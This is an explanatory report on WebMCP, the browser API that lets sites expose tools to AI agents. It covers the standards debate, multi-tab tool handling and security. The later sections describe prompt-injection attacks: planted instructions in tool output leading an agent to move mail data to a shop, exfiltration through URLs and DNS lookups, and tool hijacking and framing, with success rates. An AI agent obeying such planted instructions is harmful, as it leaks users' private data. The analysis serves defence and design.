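An unattended agent should normally use a company's backend server, if there is one, rather than a page-exposed tool. Suppose a user wants to know each morning whether the fare from Calais to Dover has dropped. With the ferry company's backend, the agent can get the prices with one request. With a page-exposed tool, it has to start a browser, load the page and wait for the tool to appear before it can request them. The company can also control the backend more easily, because it can issue the agent credentials that allow it to read fares but not to buy tickets, whereas a page-exposed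 tool runs inside the user's whole session.

Many companies don't have a dedicated server for this. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's explainer notes that they would have to write one and reproduce the user's login and current state there. Alex Nahas wrote his extension because of similar login problems. WebMCP attracts companies because it saves work by letting developers reuse the code already in their pages, but a company that also has to build a backend loses much of that saving.

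Some functions don't naturally belong on a server. Farolino mentioned filtering the items on a page and adding an overlay in a picture editor. Suppose a user has an unsaved drawing open and wants the agent to finish it during lunch. A tool in the page can work on the drawing directly. The company's server has no copy, so to use a tool there, the site would first have to upload the drawing and later merge the agent's changes with whatever the user had done in the meantime.

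In July, Cáceres suggested a variation in which a website would link to a description of the functions on its server, so that an agent could operate the service without the user interface. This would make the server easier to find, since the user or the app currently has to add it. The company would still have to build the server and handle logins there.

This is good advice for companies that can afford a backend. It helps a user much less if their ferry company has only a website, because the user can't make the company build anything else.

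### Could better HTML replace the tools?

The WebKit team objects to page-exposed tools whether or not a person is watching. In the statement quoted by Grigsby, Mike Wyrzykowski argues that when an agent struggles with a site, the page's description of its controls is incomplete. The WebKit team would complete it with HTML and ARIA, a set of attributes that tell screen readers and other assistive technology what each control is for. Labelling an unlabelled button, for example, would help a blind user as well as an agent. The team regards the agent as a kind of assistive technology, which should operate a site as its user would.

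If sites describe their functions separately for agents, companies may focus on those descriptions and neglect the labels that screen readers need. In August 2025, the Web Machine Learning Community Group wanted assistive technology to be able to call WebMCP's tools directly, but the current version of its explainer states that assistive technology is not meant to read the tools and that agents should act as intermediaries for people who use assistive technology.

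Under this arrangement, a disabled person benefits from the tools only by using an agent. The W3C's accessibility group discussed this problem on 8 July, and its minutes note that people may not want agents enabled all the time, for privacy or security reasons (W3C, 2026). Yet some people benefit greatly. Osman cites Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader. She has described an assistant that lets her search a shop, ask about a product and add it to her basket by voice. This is almost the only way she has been able to shop for clothes independently.

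In a passage quoted by Hidde, WebKit also doubts that tools make agents more reliable, because the agent still has to choose a tool by its name and description. Agents in nekuda's benchmark succeeded more often with tools than without them, which is evidence against this, at least for well-made tools. The benchmark did not test misleading tools or tools whose descriptions no longer matched the page, so it doesn't fully answer WebKit's objection.

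Supporters of WebMCP answer that HTML cannot describe everything a site does. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying the API on Shopify's storefronts, named tools for managing orders, showing a product variant and searching a shop's policies, among others. He expected that defining even some of these actions in HTML would take years, and that other kinds of site would need entirely different ones. Idan Levin added that HTML would have to describe each action's inputs, results and side effects before an agent could call it directly, and he argued that HTML would then contain its own tool layer.

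In his comment to the Architecture Group, Farolino pointed to Apple, whose browser team opposes the proposal. He said that Apple's assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps only through App Intents, functions that an app declares for the system to call, even though Mac apps are known for their accessibility. The comparison weakens the claim that good labels are enough, but users install Mac apps deliberately, whereas a browser may open a page from an unknown site after one click on a link.

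The declarative variant of WebMCP, which uses ordinary HTML forms, is a possible compromise. Osman argues that such a tool can't get out of sync with the page, since its schema comes from the form's own controls. Atkinson asked in August why the designers hadn't started with this variant, since the web usually gets a simple declarative feature first and a more complex scripted one later. As an example of what can go wrong with scripts, Cáceres later cited a demonstration that put limits such as minimum and maximum values in text for the model, although HTML already has attributes for them.

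A form suits the ferry search, but it can't easily represent the picture editor. Andrew Nolan of Microsoft told the meeting that the developers he talks to always ask for the scripted variant and never mention the declarative one. It would make sense for a site to use forms wherever they fit and scripts for the rest, because it would then have fewer functions that only an agent can reach.

Better HTML would also help headless agents, because a headless browser reads the same labels as one with a window. But the HTML still has to be in a page. In the August meeting, Farolino said that a solution based only on markup would rule out headless use from a service worker.

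### Tools that run without a page

Sites already use service workers to receive messages when none of their pages is open, and the browser stops the worker when it has nothing left to do. The April 2026 specification of WebMCP leaves out service workers, but several people have discussed adding them.

cmwen, in *The Discovery Problem*, an undated blog post, describes how this might work for a calendar. The user first installs the calendar's website as an app, and its service worker registers a tool called `addToCalendar`. Later the user tells an agent to add lunch with Sarah at noon tomorrow. The browser passes the call to the worker, which sends the details to the calendar's server, and the agent reports that the lunch is in the calendar. No window opens. The browser asks for permission only the first time a particular agent uses the tool.

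The worker runs in the user's browser, so it can normally use the user's existing login, and the company doesn't need a separate authorisation system as it would for a backend MCP server. But the user's computer has to be on. The worker also can't access the contents of a page, so it couldn't finish the unsaved drawing.

An agent can't use a worker's tools unless it knows about them. For an installed app, the browser could keep a list. For other sites, Walderman and colleagues considered a manifest, a file that lists the names, descriptions and schemas of a site's tools and that an agent could fetch with a single request. In cmwen's example, a user wants a red dress for less than $200, and the agent has to load one shop after another to find out which have a search tool. With manifests, it could skip the shops that don't.

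A manifest contains no executable code, so the function itself has to be elsewhere. Walderman and colleagues suggested that the browser could send each call to the site as an event, much as it already sends network requests to a service worker. Combining the two ideas, the ferry company's worker might contain the following code, which no browser supports:

```js
self.addEventListener('toolcall', event => {
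  if (event.name === 'search-ferries') {
    event.respondWith(findCrossings(event.arguments));
  }
});
```

The designers decided against making manifests the only way to declare tools, because a fixed list can't change when the user logs in or opens a document. If the list were part of the existing manifest for web apps, users would also have to install each site before its tools became available. cmwen adds that a public list would show a company's functions to its competitors, and that developers would have to keep two descriptions of each tool in sync.

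The current explainer leaves room for adding static declarations later. Its list of non-goals is also shorter than in 2025 and no longer includes helping agents discover sites.

A tool in a page acts on that page, but a service worker can serve several of the site's tabs at once, so it has to match each call to the right tab. If a user has a work calendar in one tab and a family calendar in another, and asks an agent in each to move the lunch to Friday, the worker has to connect each request to the right calendar.

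Walderman and colleagues considered making tools available only in service workers and concluded that this would require a session object to link each agent to its window. They rejected the design because it complicated the architecture and forced every developer to add a service worker. Their objection is much weaker if service workers are an optional addition.

A session identifier could direct calls correctly even if the worker had no information about who made the agent. If no tab is open, though, the worker has no window to match the call to. A person with two accounts on the same site would have to tell the agent which one to use, or the browser would have to save that choice.

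**Installing a worker on demand.** cmwen treats installing an app as a sign that the user trusts the site, and limits the tools to sites the user has chosen to install. A browser could instead install a service worker when an agent first needs it, as Chrome already can for some web-based payment apps when a shop requests payment.

Installing a worker for a site the user has never visited would be convenient for public services such as a train timetable. It would help less with the calendar, because the user would have no login there. It would also remove the sign of trust that an earlier visit provides. An agent that followed a planted instruction could install a hostile site's worker, which would remain in the browser after the task. The browser should therefore ask the user before installing a worker, or delete the worker when the task ends.

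**Opening a window.** Some tool calls need a person partway through. cmwen suggests that a service worker could open a window for a payment and handle simpler actions in the background. Under current browser rules, a service worker can generally open a window only right after the user does something, such as clicking a notification. Unless browser makers created an exception for tool calls, the worker would have to show a notification and wait for a click. Either way, the payment has to wait if the user is away.

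Tools in service workers conflict with the non-goal on headless browsing because they would run without a page. They don't always conflict with the requirement for human oversight, since a user who asks the agent for a lunch appointment, for example, is present and reads its reply. But without a page, the user sees only what the agent reports and has to open the calendar to check that the appointment is on the right day.

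The non-goals no longer match what Farolino says about the API's future. In August he listed background operations among the advantages of Apple's App Intents and wrote that the web could support them with service workers, according to the W3C's copy of his comment. If the community group wants to pursue this, it should revise its non-goals and work out what happens when a background tool needs a login or an approval. It could sensibly start with tools that only look something up.

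### Mozilla and the Architecture Group

Mozilla's published position is neutral, but Farolino has described Mozilla as more supportive. In August he wrote that it agreed on the need for a tool layer beyond HTML and especially supported the scripted API, though it had opinions about the design. On 9 October he described the changes Google was working on with Mozilla as necessary to gain Mozilla's support. He also asked the Architecture Group to wait for Mozilla's updated position and the W3C's annual meeting before publishing the group's own position.

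The Architecture Group has been divided since it began its review in June. Christian Liebel liked the proposal and thought the API felt right for developers. Cáceres, who also contributed to WebKit's position, thought it was very bad for the web. In September, Liebel recommended that the group report a lack of consensus and set out the arguments on each side. Other members wanted to use the group's influence while the design could still change. Community notes hosted by W3C had already included a warning that the current design could become "effectively permanent" as implementation sped up.

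In October the members spent part of two meetings discussing what to call their verdict. They had used "satisfied with concerns" before, and at least one working group had paid attention to "satisfied" and ignored "with concerns". One alternative was "proceed with caution".

The W3C TAG's interim comment of 26 October carried no label. The TAG acknowledged that WebMCP addresses the slowness and brittleness of agents that work through a page's interface, but warned that tools could remove an incentive to build accessible sites. Some members wanted the designers to finish the declarative variant before browsers released the scripted one. The TAG also noted that a tool's success still depends on the model and on the language of the tool's description, which could be a problem for small on-device models. It suggested a new name, such as "Tools", because the API has little to do with MCP.

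One of the comment's concerns is that users may not know which tools a site has unless they ask the agent. The comment doesn't mention headless browsers, unattended runs or service workers, but this concern applies especially to them, because a user with the page open can at least compare the agent's answer with what is on the screen.

The group plans to publish a separate document on agentic browsing, covering security, privacy and how users delegate their identity to agents. As of 24 November, the October comment was the latest entry in the public record of the review.

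## How does an agent use tools in several tabs at once?

An agent with five tabs open may have five lists of tools, because each page registers its own. WebMCP doesn't merge them. The program that runs the agent has to select which lists to pass to the model, detect when they change and send each call to the right page.

There can also be more tool lists than tabs. The August 2025 proposal from Walderman and colleagues allowed only a top-level page, such as the main page in a tab, to offer tools. Klepper and Beaufort explain that embedded frames can now offer them too, although a frame from another origin needs the page's permission. A shop's page with a delivery company's map inside it might therefore have two lists.

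### Which tools the model sees

An ordinary page can't collect tools from other tabs. *WebMCP executeTool across trees*, a test in the Web Platform Tests suite that browser makers share, opens a second window on the same site and registers a tool there. When the first page requests tools, it must get an empty list, and when it tries to run the other window's tool, the call must fail. A chat assistant that a shop builds into its own page therefore can't use the tools of a calendar open in another tab. Using tools across tabs requires an agent built into the browser, a browser extension or an outside program.

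A fuller draft of the specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group describes a snapshot, called an observation, for the browser's built-in agent. To make one, the browser goes through a tab's frames, collects each document's tools under that document's identifier, and may add screenshots or other content. According to the draft, a browser may do this for any tab at any time, but typically does it while the user is interacting with the agent and has web content in view. A built-in agent may therefore get no tools from a background tab, even if the page has registered some.

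An outside program has to keep track of each tab separately. If it uses its connection to one tab to call a tool in another, Chromium returns the error "FrameId does not belong to current target".

Showing the model every tool list can use many tokens. Suppose an agent has five shops open, each with ten tools, and each tool takes 150 tokens to describe. The lists then take up 7,500 tokens, more than the median for a whole task with tools in nekuda's benchmark. Short summaries like those of agent-browser therefore become more useful as the number of tabs grows.

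### Telling tools apart

A tool's name has to be unique only within its own document. An agent comparing two Shopify storefronts, for example, will find two tools called `proceed_to_checkout`, which it can tell apart by their origins. If the user has a work calendar and a family calendar open in separate tabs on the same site, the origins are identical, so the agent also needs to know which tab each tool belongs to.

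Two frames in one tab can also have tools with the same name. According to agent-browser's documentation, the model should add the frame's identifier to the call in this case. In Puppeteer's source code, Google (2026) stores tools by frame and then by name, but a function returns them as a single flat list. The ferry program shown earlier takes the first tool in that list with the right name, so it could call the wrong one if an embedded frame also registered a `search-ferries` tool.

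Model interfaces generally require unique tool names too. The agent's developer can rename them, for example to `tab2_search_products`, or give the model one general command that takes a tab, a frame and a tool name.

Even a frame identifier can lead to the wrong page, because a frame usually keeps its identifier when it navigates. Chromium's code looks up the frame and runs the tool with the requested name in whatever document the frame now holds. Suppose an agent decides to call `proceed_to_checkout` in one Shopify shop, but the user follows a link in that tab to another Shopify shop before the call arrives. The second shop has a tool with the same name, so the call could open the checkout there. The agent's program should compare the page's current origin with the expected one just before each call.

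### When a page navigates or closes

When a tab moves to a new document, the program has to drop the old tools and wait for new ones. Puppeteer removes a frame's tools when the browser destroys the script environment they belong to. agent-browser sends the model a new summary to replace the old one, even if only a tool's schema has changed, because the model may have fetched the earlier schema and would otherwise keep using it.

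Calls that are already running need separate treatment. Web Platform Tests' *WebMCP executeTool with Target Frame Detachment* expects different errors depending on whether the tool's frame disappears before the call starts or during it. *WebMCP executeTool with Target Navigation*, from the same suite, expects a running call to fail when the tool's page navigates away. The suite also requires the browser to signal a tool to stop if the frame that called it, such as one containing a chat assistant, navigates to another page.

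When a tab navigates, the browser sometimes keeps the old page frozen in memory so that the Back button works instantly. According to a comment in Chromium's code, a page that called one of the old page's tools through the ordinary web API is notified of the failed call only when the browser destroys the tool's document. The DevTools Protocol and Chrome's agent code end the call as soon as the tab has navigated, so agents that use them don't have to wait.

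A site can also withdraw a tool while its page stays open. Since Chrome 153, it can do this without interrupting a call in progress, so a shop can remove its search tool while the last search finishes. Klepper and Beaufort describe the function `waitForToolsUntil()`, available from Chrome 160, which lets a page that registers its tools late ask agents to wait up to 10 seconds for them. An agent with five slow tabs can wait for all of them at the same time.

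### Three shops and a calendar

Suppose a user wants a particular tent for less than €200, delivered before a trip on Saturday 12 December. The agent has to compare three shops and take the user to the checkout of the cheapest one that can deliver in time. Once the user has paid, the agent should add the delivery date to the calendar. The sites and tools in this example are invented.

| Step | Tools available | What enters the model's context | In parallel? |
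|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the shops | `search_products` in each shop | The user's request and three tool summaries | Yes |
| 2. Search for the tent | `search_products` in each shop | Three sets of results, with prices and product numbers | Yes |
| 3. Open the product pages | `get_delivery` and `add_to_cart` in each shop | Three new tool summaries | Yes |
| 4. Ask for delivery dates | `get_delivery` and `add_to_cart` in each shop | €189 on 9 December, €175 on 15 December, €196 on 8 December | Yes |
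| 5. Fill the first shop's cart and go to the checkout | `add_to_cart`, then no tools on the checkout page | The contents of the cart and the total | No |
| 6. Wait for the user to pay | `get_order` on the confirmation page | The order number and the confirmed date, now 10 December | No |
| 7. Open the calendar and add the delivery | `list_events` and `add_event` in the calendar | Confirmation that the calendar has the delivery | No |

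The first four steps can run in parallel across the shops because none of them depends on another shop's results. If the searches take two, three and five seconds, the agent has all the results after five seconds instead of ten. The model can also request all three searches in one reply, which saves two rounds of waiting for the model. Within each tab, the steps still have to happen in order. For example, the agent can't ask for a delivery date until the product page has registered `get_delivery`.

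With Puppeteer, the first two steps might look like this:

```js
const shops = [
  'https://alpine.example/',
  'https://basecamp.example/',
  'https://cairn.example/'
];

const results = await Promise.all(shops.map(async address => {
  const tab = await chrome.newPage();
  await tab.goto(address);
  const search = tab.webmcp.tools().find(entry =>
    entry.name === 'search_products' &&
    entry.frame === tab.mainFrame());
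  const reply = search
    ? await search.execute({ query: 'Ridge 2 tent' })
    : null;
  return { address, reply };
}));
```

`Promise.all` starts the work in all three tabs and waits for every tab to finish. The check on `entry.frame` excludes tools from embedded frames, and each result keeps its shop's address so the program doesn't mix up the prices. If a shop has no search tool, its reply is `null` and the agent can search that site by clicking. In an ordinary browser window, at least two of the shops would be in background tabs, where slower timers could cancel out much of the time saved.

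From step 5 on, the agent should do one thing at a time. If it filled all three carts in parallel to save time, it would have to empty two of them. If the shops' tools placed orders immediately, the user could end up buying three tents.

The agent has to wait for the confirmation page before it creates the calendar entry. By step 7 the model's context contains two delivery dates from the same shop, the estimate of 9 December and the confirmed date of 10 December. If the model uses the estimate, it makes a valid call with the wrong date. A well-designed program would store the confirmed date separately and check the calendar entry against it.

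Opening the calendar late saves tokens and keeps the user's appointments out of the model's context while the agent deals with the shops. If the agent had opened it at the start, the calendar's tools would have been useless for six steps.

### What current products do

ChatGPT's agent can open several tabs during one task and move between them, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that page-exposed tools, which OpenAI calls Site tools, do not carry over to another page or website. ChatGPT doesn't support tools that come only from embedded content. It could handle the tent example if the shops and the calendar put their tools in their main pages.

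The user might have to sign in to the calendar again, because the built-in browser doesn't share Chrome's logins. OpenAI also has an extension that works with the user's existing Chrome tabs and sessions, but Site tools work only in the built-in browser, so the user has to choose between existing logins and tool calls. The third option, OpenAI's cloud browser, is the one intended for continuing tasks in the background, but it doesn't have Site tools either.

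agent-browser announces the tools of its active tab and the frames in it. The active tab is the one that receives the program's commands, and it need not be visible to anyone. In the tent example, the model would go to each shop in turn. It can start a slow call with the option `--detach` and collect the result later by the call's number. This might let it start a search in one shop and move on to the next, although the documentation does not describe using the option across tabs.

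A developer using Puppeteer can call tools in all the tabs at once, as in the program above, but has to write the bookkeeping code. This design suits comparisons best. For a general assistant, limiting tools to one tab at a time is slower but makes it harder to call the wrong shop's tool by mistake.

By the end of 2025, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser could all draw on several open tabs in one task. An assistant can compare prices at three shops by reading their tabs, without using page-exposed tools, so these features are not evidence that the assistants can call tools across tabs. For agents that support WebMCP, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents* describes the browser presenting the tools together with the page's address, title and origin permission scope. An agent could use that information to tell the three shops apart, but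 not to tell apart two tabs that show the same page.

### Two agents on one page

Several agents can also share one page. A shop may have its own chat assistant while the user has one agent in the browser and another in an extension. Chromium also lets several outside programs connect to the same page at once.

These agents can interfere with each other's work without noticing. Suppose the cart contains one tent and the user asks both the shop's assistant and the browser's agent for a second one. Each reads a quantity of one and calls a tool that adds a tent, so the cart ends up with three.

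Yoav Weiss raised the problem of coordinating agents in issue 118 of the WebMCP project, titled *Agent negotiation*. The community group discussed it on 5 March 2026, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). One possible solution was a lock that would make the browser block all other agents while one was running a tool. It was modelled on pointer lock, the browser feature that gives a game exclusive use of the mouse. Dominic Farolino thought the lock might be "too heavy-handed". Khushal Sagar of Google thought it was too early to solve the problem, as long as the design left room for a rule that only one agent runs at a time.

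The objection is reasonable because, in the hotel demonstration, a lock would stop another agent from looking up the breakfast times while the booking tool waited for the user. An agent that crashed could also block the page until the lock expired.

A lock on the page would also miss some collisions. If the user has the same shop open in two tabs, both normally show the same cart, because the shop's server stores it. Two agents could each lock one tab and still change the cart at the same time. The shop can prevent this by giving the cart a version number that goes up with every change. Each agent sends the number it last read along with its change, and the server rejects the change if that number is out of date. In the example with the extra tent, the second agent would get an error, read the cart again and find two tents already there. The version check also catches changes made by the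 user, and agents that are only reading never have to wait.

Farolino preferred to let the site's developer handle concurrency. The group moved towards a shared list of tools, which it could later extend to limit which tools each agent sees. Google's reference page of 26 November does not describe a lock.

Kryspin Ziemski argued in the March meeting that agents need to know what other agents are doing, and that this matters more than concurrency. He proposed a channel for messages between agents so that, for example, a shop's assistant would find out if the browser's agent started a checkout. Farolino asked whether the browser could send a tool's result to every agent on the page, and Ziemski agreed that this was what was missing. Doing so would also send the result to agents that the user hadn't asked for help. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft put more of the responsibility on sites, which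 can choose not to expose a tool if they don't want the browser's agent to use it.

The user can also interfere with an agent, since both work on the same live page. In the explainer from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, Jen uses a design site with a tool called `order-prints`, which orders "the current design". Jen has three versions of her flyer. If she asks for ten copies and then opens another version, the tool may order that one. She could notice the mistake at the checkout. A safer tool would take the design's number as an input, so that the order didn't depend on which version was open when the call arrived.

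### When the page changes before the agent acts

An agent can act on old information even when nobody else is using the page. After the agent reads the page, scripts, timers and network replies can change it while the model is choosing an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability. An attacker can exploit the delay by replacing a harmless button with a different one after the agent has read the page.

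The tool list can be out of date for the same reason. According to the community group's draft, the built-in agent runs in parallel with the page's scripts, and the event that announces a change in the tools has no guaranteed timing relative to other tasks on the page.

Working in several tabs makes the delay longer. If an agent spends 20 seconds in each of three shops, the first shop's price is 40 seconds old when the agent finishes with the third. If the user comes back to pay after lunch, the price may be an hour old.

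*Atomicity for Agents* proposes checking the page for relevant changes immediately before the action. This reduces the risk of acting on a changed page but can't remove it, because the page can still change between the check and the click. The browser treats the agent as another source of input and can't combine the check and the click into one step.

Page-exposed tools remove part of the problem because a call doesn't depend on the position of a button. But a tool that opens "the first result" will open the wrong product if the list has been re-sorted. Using a product number avoids this because it still refers to the same product. When a tool returns such numbers for later calls, Klepper and Beaufort recommend describing them in an output schema, which Chrome supports from version 159.

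A well-designed tool can also combine the check and the action. The agent could call a purchase tool with this input:

```json
{
  "productId": "ridge-2",
  "maxPrice": 190,
  "deliverBy": "2026-12-11"
}
```

The shop's server would check the price and delivery date as it stored the order, and refuse the order if either no longer met the conditions. An agent that works by clicking can't make an order conditional in this way. But the site's developer has to build these conditions into the tool, and the user has to trust the shop to apply them.

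### How well do agents work across sites?

Agents still have difficulty with tasks that involve several sites. *GTA* (2026) tested Browser Use, an agent that works in a real browser, on questions that required information from two health sites. The agent succeeded on 12.5% of questions for Mayo Clinic and WebMD, 8.2% for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and WebMD, and 4.2% for Drugs.com and CVS Health. Its success rates were much higher when it needed only one site.

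This doesn't show that moving between sites caused the failures. An agent that succeeds on each site 35% of the time would complete a two-site task about 12% of the time, even if switching sites caused no trouble. Real tasks may also need more than two sites. Tasks in *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for cross-site agents, involve three websites on average and as many as 14.

Dividing the work among several agents can help with long tasks. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) compared a single agent with a group of agents under a manager model on Odysseys, a set of 200 long web tasks based on real browsing. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 34%, and the median time fell by about a third. With Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, as the manager, the success rate was 32%. On two other benchmarks, the group managed by Claude succeeded somewhat more often than the single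 agent but took longer.

The agents in both studies operated sites by clicking and typing. Page-exposed tools would probably make each site's part of a task faster and more reliable, as they did in nekuda's benchmark. The model would still have to combine the answers correctly, and tools don't help much with that.

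## How can one site's data or instructions reach another through the agent?

When an agent has pages from two sites open, text from both goes into the same model. The agent may then copy private data from one site to the other, or find an instruction on one and carry it out on the other.

Alex Nahas recorded this problem soon after he wrote MCP-B, the browser extension that preceded WebMCP. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP* (Nahas, 2025) lists "Cross-Origin Data Leakage" first. The extension let the agent decide when to pass data between sites, so details from a banking app could reach a malicious site if both had tools. It also connected to every page with tools as soon as the page loaded, so a malicious page opened by a pop-up or redirect could offer tools to the agent before the user had decided to trust it.

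### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop it

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, so an agent that reads one page and types into another never triggers it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever the agent reads on the first page stays in its interaction history, the record of requests, pages and actions that the model works from. So the agent can still use it after moving to another site.

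The browser handles text the agent types as if the user had typed it. A user who pastes an address from an e-mail into a booking form has chosen to share it with the hotel, but an agent may paste it there because it is following an instruction on a web page.

The model also loses information that the browser has. A browser can tell that an advertisement in a frame comes from another company, and it can run the frame in a separate process. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that the agent usually receives the whole page as one text or one image, in which the advertisement and the shop's checkout button look much alike. The paper quotes Brave, a browser maker, calling the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions in a page. This is slightly too strong, because the policy still stops a site's own scripts from reading another site's data directly.

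Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that extending the policy to agents, by forbidding them from moving data between origins, would be neither sufficient nor necessary. An agent could still leak data within one origin, for instance by posting private account details in a public comment on the same site. The ban would also block many legitimate tasks, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops in a note-taking app. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in their benchmark, 22 required data to cross from one origin to another. Copying the tent's delivery date into the calendar, in the previous section, was also a transfer of this kind. Whether a transfer is acceptable depends on whether the user wanted that piece of data to go to that site, which can't be determined from the origins alone.

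### A mail tab and a shop tab

Suppose a user is signed in to their mail in one tab and has an unfamiliar shop open in another. A friend has recommended a desk lamp by e-mail, and the user asks the agent to find the message and get a price from the shop. The mail site has a `search_mail` tool. The shop has a `search_products` tool and a `request_quote` tool with a free-text field for a message to the seller.

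The shop's instructions reach the agent in the text that `search_products` returns about the lamp. This text includes a passage meant for AI agents, which presents a second search of the user's mail as a normal step in getting a quote. The user probably won't see this passage, because it can be in the tool's response without appearing on the page.

If the model follows the instruction, it sends private data from the user's mail to the shop. It calls `search_mail` again, finds a message from the user's bank, and calls `request_quote` with that message in the free-text field. The mail site receives a valid search from a signed-in user, and the shop receives a valid request for a quote. The agent also returns the price of the lamp, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

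The attack can also run in the other direction. Anyone who knows the user's email address can write to them, so a stranger's message could contain an instruction to order something in the shop tab. This would work even if the shop were honest, because the agent would be using the user's session there.

### What a theft requires

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent. In the example, the private data is in the mail tab, the instructions are in the shop's text, and the quote form is the way to send data out. If the agent had no access to the mail, the planted text could still mislead it, but the attacker couldn't get the bank message.

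Several signed-in tabs tend to supply all three conditions unintentionally. Every account adds private data, most sites display text from outsiders, such as reviews, comments, messages or advertisements, and any site that accepts input can receive data. Even adding one more shop to a price comparison may supply the missing condition.

The agent's ability to send data out is probably the hardest condition to remove. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that an agent can send data without a form by putting it in a web address and opening that address, which passes the data to the server. A list of approved sites didn't always prevent leaks. The security company's researchers had an agent look up non-existent subdomains of an approved site, with the stolen data in the subdomain names, so anyone who could observe the unencrypted lookups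 could read the data.

Read-only tools don't remove this condition either. A product search changes nothing in the shop, but the shop receives the search terms, and a careless or manipulated agent can put anything in them.

A single site can supply all three conditions. The same researchers sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message. The agent followed the instructions in the message and collected the names of contacts or parts of other messages. It could then send this data out through a web request or Instagram's chat.

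### Flaws in shipped browsers

Trail of Bits found these problems in several commercial agent browsers. It didn't name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't check whether the vendors have fixed the problems.

In the cross-site attack, the user asks the agent to summarise a document that contains planted instructions. The instructions redefine "summarise", so the agent treats them as the user's request and carries them out. It loads a page on another site where the user is signed in, finds a name there and sends it out in a web address. The attack works because the browser attaches the user's cookies to the agent's requests.

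The researchers compare this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is signed in. An agent makes the attack considerably worse because it reads the site's reply and can pass it on. In the older attack, the same-origin policy normally keeps the attacker from reading that reply.

Another attack silently signs the user in to the attacker's account. The malicious page contains a sign-in link of the kind that sites send by e-mail, and the agent opens it. The attacker can later read whatever the user enters in that account. A third attack works even if the user has no account on the targeted site. The agent searches for nearby restaurants, works out the user's city from the personalised results and sends it to the attacker.

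Many of the browsers also ran versions of Chromium that were weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could use an injection to send the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw and takes over the browser.

In 2025, Brave's researchers documented a similar flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Zverev and colleagues, instructions in a Reddit comment led the agent to take private data from sites where the user was signed in. Brave competes with Perplexity, but Trail of Bits's results make Brave's finding credible.

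These attacks didn't use page-exposed tools. The agents fetched pages, opened links and read what they found, so a browser without WebMCP can have all of these flaws.

### What page-exposed tools add

Page-exposed tools give an attacker new places to put instructions and new ways to collect data. Huang (2025), of Microsoft, covers most of them in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides for the W3C group. Huang assumed that agents would have the user's identity, stored details about the user, and access to several sites.

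Tool poisoning becomes more dangerous when several tabs are open, because the model reads the tools' descriptions before it calls any of them. If the agent's program passes the model the tools from every open tab, a shop's tool descriptions can influence the agent while it works on the user's mail, even if the user never asks for anything from the shop.

A site can also change its tools after the user has decided to trust them. Willison describes this trick among backend MCP servers, along with "shadowing", in which a malicious server intercepts calls meant for a trusted one. On the web, the shop could do this by registering its own tool called `search_mail`. A program that selects tools by name alone might then send the user's mail query to the shop. Labelling each tool with its tab and origin protects against this misrouting and helps prevent accidental mix-ups.

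An honest site's tools can still return planted text, because some of them must return what outsiders have written. Google advises sites to mark such tools with `untrustedContentHint` and agent developers to treat the marked output with extra care. A dishonest site can omit the hint, so an agent shouldn't assume that unmarked output is safe. Tool responses also arrive mid-task, when the model may already have private data from other tabs.

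A site can use a tool's inputs to collect personal data without any hidden instruction. The WebMCP explainer once described an agent that filled in a shopper's dress size from stored personal details. Huang points out that a dress search with inputs for size and price is harmless, but that a site could add age, pregnancy and location to build a profile of a visitor who hasn't signed in. The model may fill in these fields because the schema lists them. With several tabs open, it could look up missing values, for example by finding a due date in the user's calendar. A person filling in a form would probably wonder why a dress shop needed these details, but a tool call happens out of sight and the answers match the schema.

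Inputs can carry instructions as well as data. If the receiving site has its own AI model that reads them, an agent may carry text planted on one site to that model. Huang also gives the example of a bank that exposes a tool for resetting passwords. Once the bank's page is open in a signed-in tab, an instruction planted on any other site could get the agent to call the tool.

Finally, a tool may do something other than its description suggests. Huang's example is `finalizeCart`, which might show the cart or complete the purchase. He notes that such ambiguity isn't really a security concern, which is fair when it is an honest mistake, but a dishonest shop can mislead the agent on purpose. A tool described as estimating delivery times could store the user's full address and sell it while still returning a correct estimate.

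### An experiment with poisoned tools

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an attacker can manipulate a page's tools while an agent is using them. The attacker controls a third-party script the site has loaded, such as an advertising component. The script runs in the same page as the site's own code and can register or remove tools. The study doesn't involve a second tab.

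The agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each had four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out a shopping cart with a coupon, and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server.

The attacks fall into two classes. In tool hijacking, the script replaces a legitimate tool with its own. It can withdraw the real tool through its abort signal and register a fake under the same name, or it can register the fake first, so the real tool is rejected as a duplicate. In tool framing, the script leaves the legitimate tools in place and adds another that looks like a normal part of the work, for example with an instruction in its description to call it before sending any e-mail.

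| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the real tool and replace it | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register the fake tool first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Instruction in the description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Instruction in a description of 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combination of both classes | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |
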